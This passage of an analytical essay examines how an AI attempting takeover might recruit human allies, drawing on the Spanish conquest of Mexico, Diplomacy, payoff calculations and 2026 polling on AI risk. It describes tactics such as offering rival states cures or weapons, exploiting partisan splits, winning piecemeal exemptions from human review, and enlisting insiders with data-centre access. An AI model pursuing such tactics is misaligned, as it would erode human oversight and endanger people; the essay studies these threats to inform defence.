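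None of these precautions addressed the most important danger, which was long-term Spanish rule. Carballo explains that a dominant Mexican city would tax its subjects without trying to control their politics, religion or economy directly, so the allies did not expect the kind of rule that Spain imposed. Navarrete thinks they expected the war to end in the traditional way, with the Aztecs negotiating a surrender and their city surviving. The Tlaxcalans could test whether Cortés would fight beside them next month, but they could not test what Spain would do to the country over the next twenty years or know how many more Spaniards would come.

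In return for helping the Spanish, Tlaxcala bargained for partial autonomy, which it kept for the rest of the sixteenth century, though within an exploitative colonial system. A faction that helped an AI might likewise end up better off than those that resisted, but still lose the power to decide its own future.

### How far does the example apply?

Readers objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. He added a caveat that such conquests might be possible only in times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. This dispute matters less for recruitment than the order of events, because Tlaxcala allied with Cortés in September 1519 and smallpox didn't reach central Mexico until the following year. The epidemic may help explain why the Spaniards won and how they later dominated their allies, but it can't explain why Tlaxcala joined them.

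A more serious objection is that Cortés arrived in a region where many cities already wanted to overthrow the Aztecs, and an AI might find fewer factions that desperate. Kokotajlo replies that Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with the help of local allies, and without a plague or civil war. But Afonso took only ports, not whole empires. Still, an AI would not need the whole world to be in disorder if a few capable states already feared their rivals more than they feared the AI.

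The comparison between the Tlaxcalans and an AI's human allies is weakest in what each could know beforehand. The Tlaxcalans had no experience of Spanish colonial rule, and Hassig writes that they learned what would follow the Aztecs' defeat "only too late". Nobody has experienced an AI takeover either, but people can read about the conquest of Mexico, and they have publicly discussed AI takeover for years, before any known attempt.

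That knowledge should make recruitment harder. In the earlier example of a faction whose growth depended on the AI's deal, the trust the faction needs in the AI rises from 22% to 76% if betrayal would give the faction a payoff of −100 instead of 0. The AI would have to convince the faction that it was very trustworthy or that it couldn't do so much harm.

### Does worry lead to joint action?

Americans are worried about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that, in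 the same survey, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Slightly less than half considered competing with China highly important.

Most voters who think AI is likely to drive humanity extinct have other priorities. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. More than nine in ten of that group did not name AI as one of their two top issues, and only 6% of all voters surveyed did.

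People who share the fear also disagree about what to do. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a Politico survey from September in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Yet 48% wanted to pause its development and 31% wanted it to continue. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

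The issue may also be becoming more partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. Since then, the share has risen to 61% among liberals, while among conservatives it is 44%. If opposing AI became part of one party's identity, an AI could look for allies in the other.

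None of these surveys asked what people would do if an AI offered their country a cure or a weapon. Quinnipiac found much more worry about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. A rival state with an AI ally would fit that fear, so it might provoke a strong reaction. But people might then blame the rival and accept help from another AI to defend themselves.

Governments have acknowledged the danger but have not agreed on a response. In November 2023, the United States, China and more than two dozen other countries endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most advanced AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, intended or not, but set no binding limits on AI. In September 2026, the American senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI favoured slowing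 down. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

Suppose two rival governments each receive an offer from an AI. Even if both fear the AI and would most like everyone to refuse, they may fail to unite if each doubts the other.

| What the two governments do | Value to the first government |
|---|---|
| Both refuse | 4 |
| It accepts and the other refuses | 3 |
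| Both accept | 2 |
| It refuses and the other accepts | 0 |

If p is the chance that the other government refuses, refusing is worth 4p on average and accepting is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so refusing is better only if p is above 67%. If greater awareness of the danger leads both governments to see a world in which everyone accepts as worth only 1, the threshold falls to 50%. A threshold remains because refusing alone is still the worst outcome. Each government therefore needs some way to see what the other is doing, which Diplomacy players get every turn when they read out their orders.

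People would also have to act while they still could. Park and Tegmark describe how some digital artists tried to organise against AI image generators in 2022, while others considered the threat exaggerated. Within a year, the images had improved so much that many artists lost work. Hollywood writers, by contrast, went on strike in 2023, while studios still depended on them, and after 146 days won significant protections against AI. Their union could act quickly because it already existed and its members had similar interests. Humanity has no such organisation, and some people expect to profit from AI.

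### People who would help knowingly

Everyone in Diplomacy wants to win, so nobody supports the leader out of conviction, as some people might support an AI. Park and Tegmark quote the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who told a conference in Shanghai that people should not resist "succession" to AI but should "embrace it and prepare for it". Sutton thought this future both inevitable and good, but he was not offering to help an AI break the law. Still, someone with such views would not need to be deceived about an AI's aims, and warnings that AI might replace humanity would not deter them.

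Other people might hold the milder view that society should openly and gradually hand more decisions to AI. Holding this view is very different from helping an AI seize power, but an AI could still take advantage of people who hold it. It could ask a sympathetic official for one more exemption from human review, and the official could grant it openly as a matter of policy. Each exemption might be legal and reversible on its own, but together they could make the AI much harder to remove.

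No poll has measured how many people would knowingly help an AI take power, but even a very small number could matter. One in a thousand American adults would be more than 250,000 people. Most would have nothing an AI needed, and any of them might report it. But a handful with access to data centres, laboratories or government systems could help it more than a large popular movement, and public opposition would not stop them unless someone noticed what they were doing.
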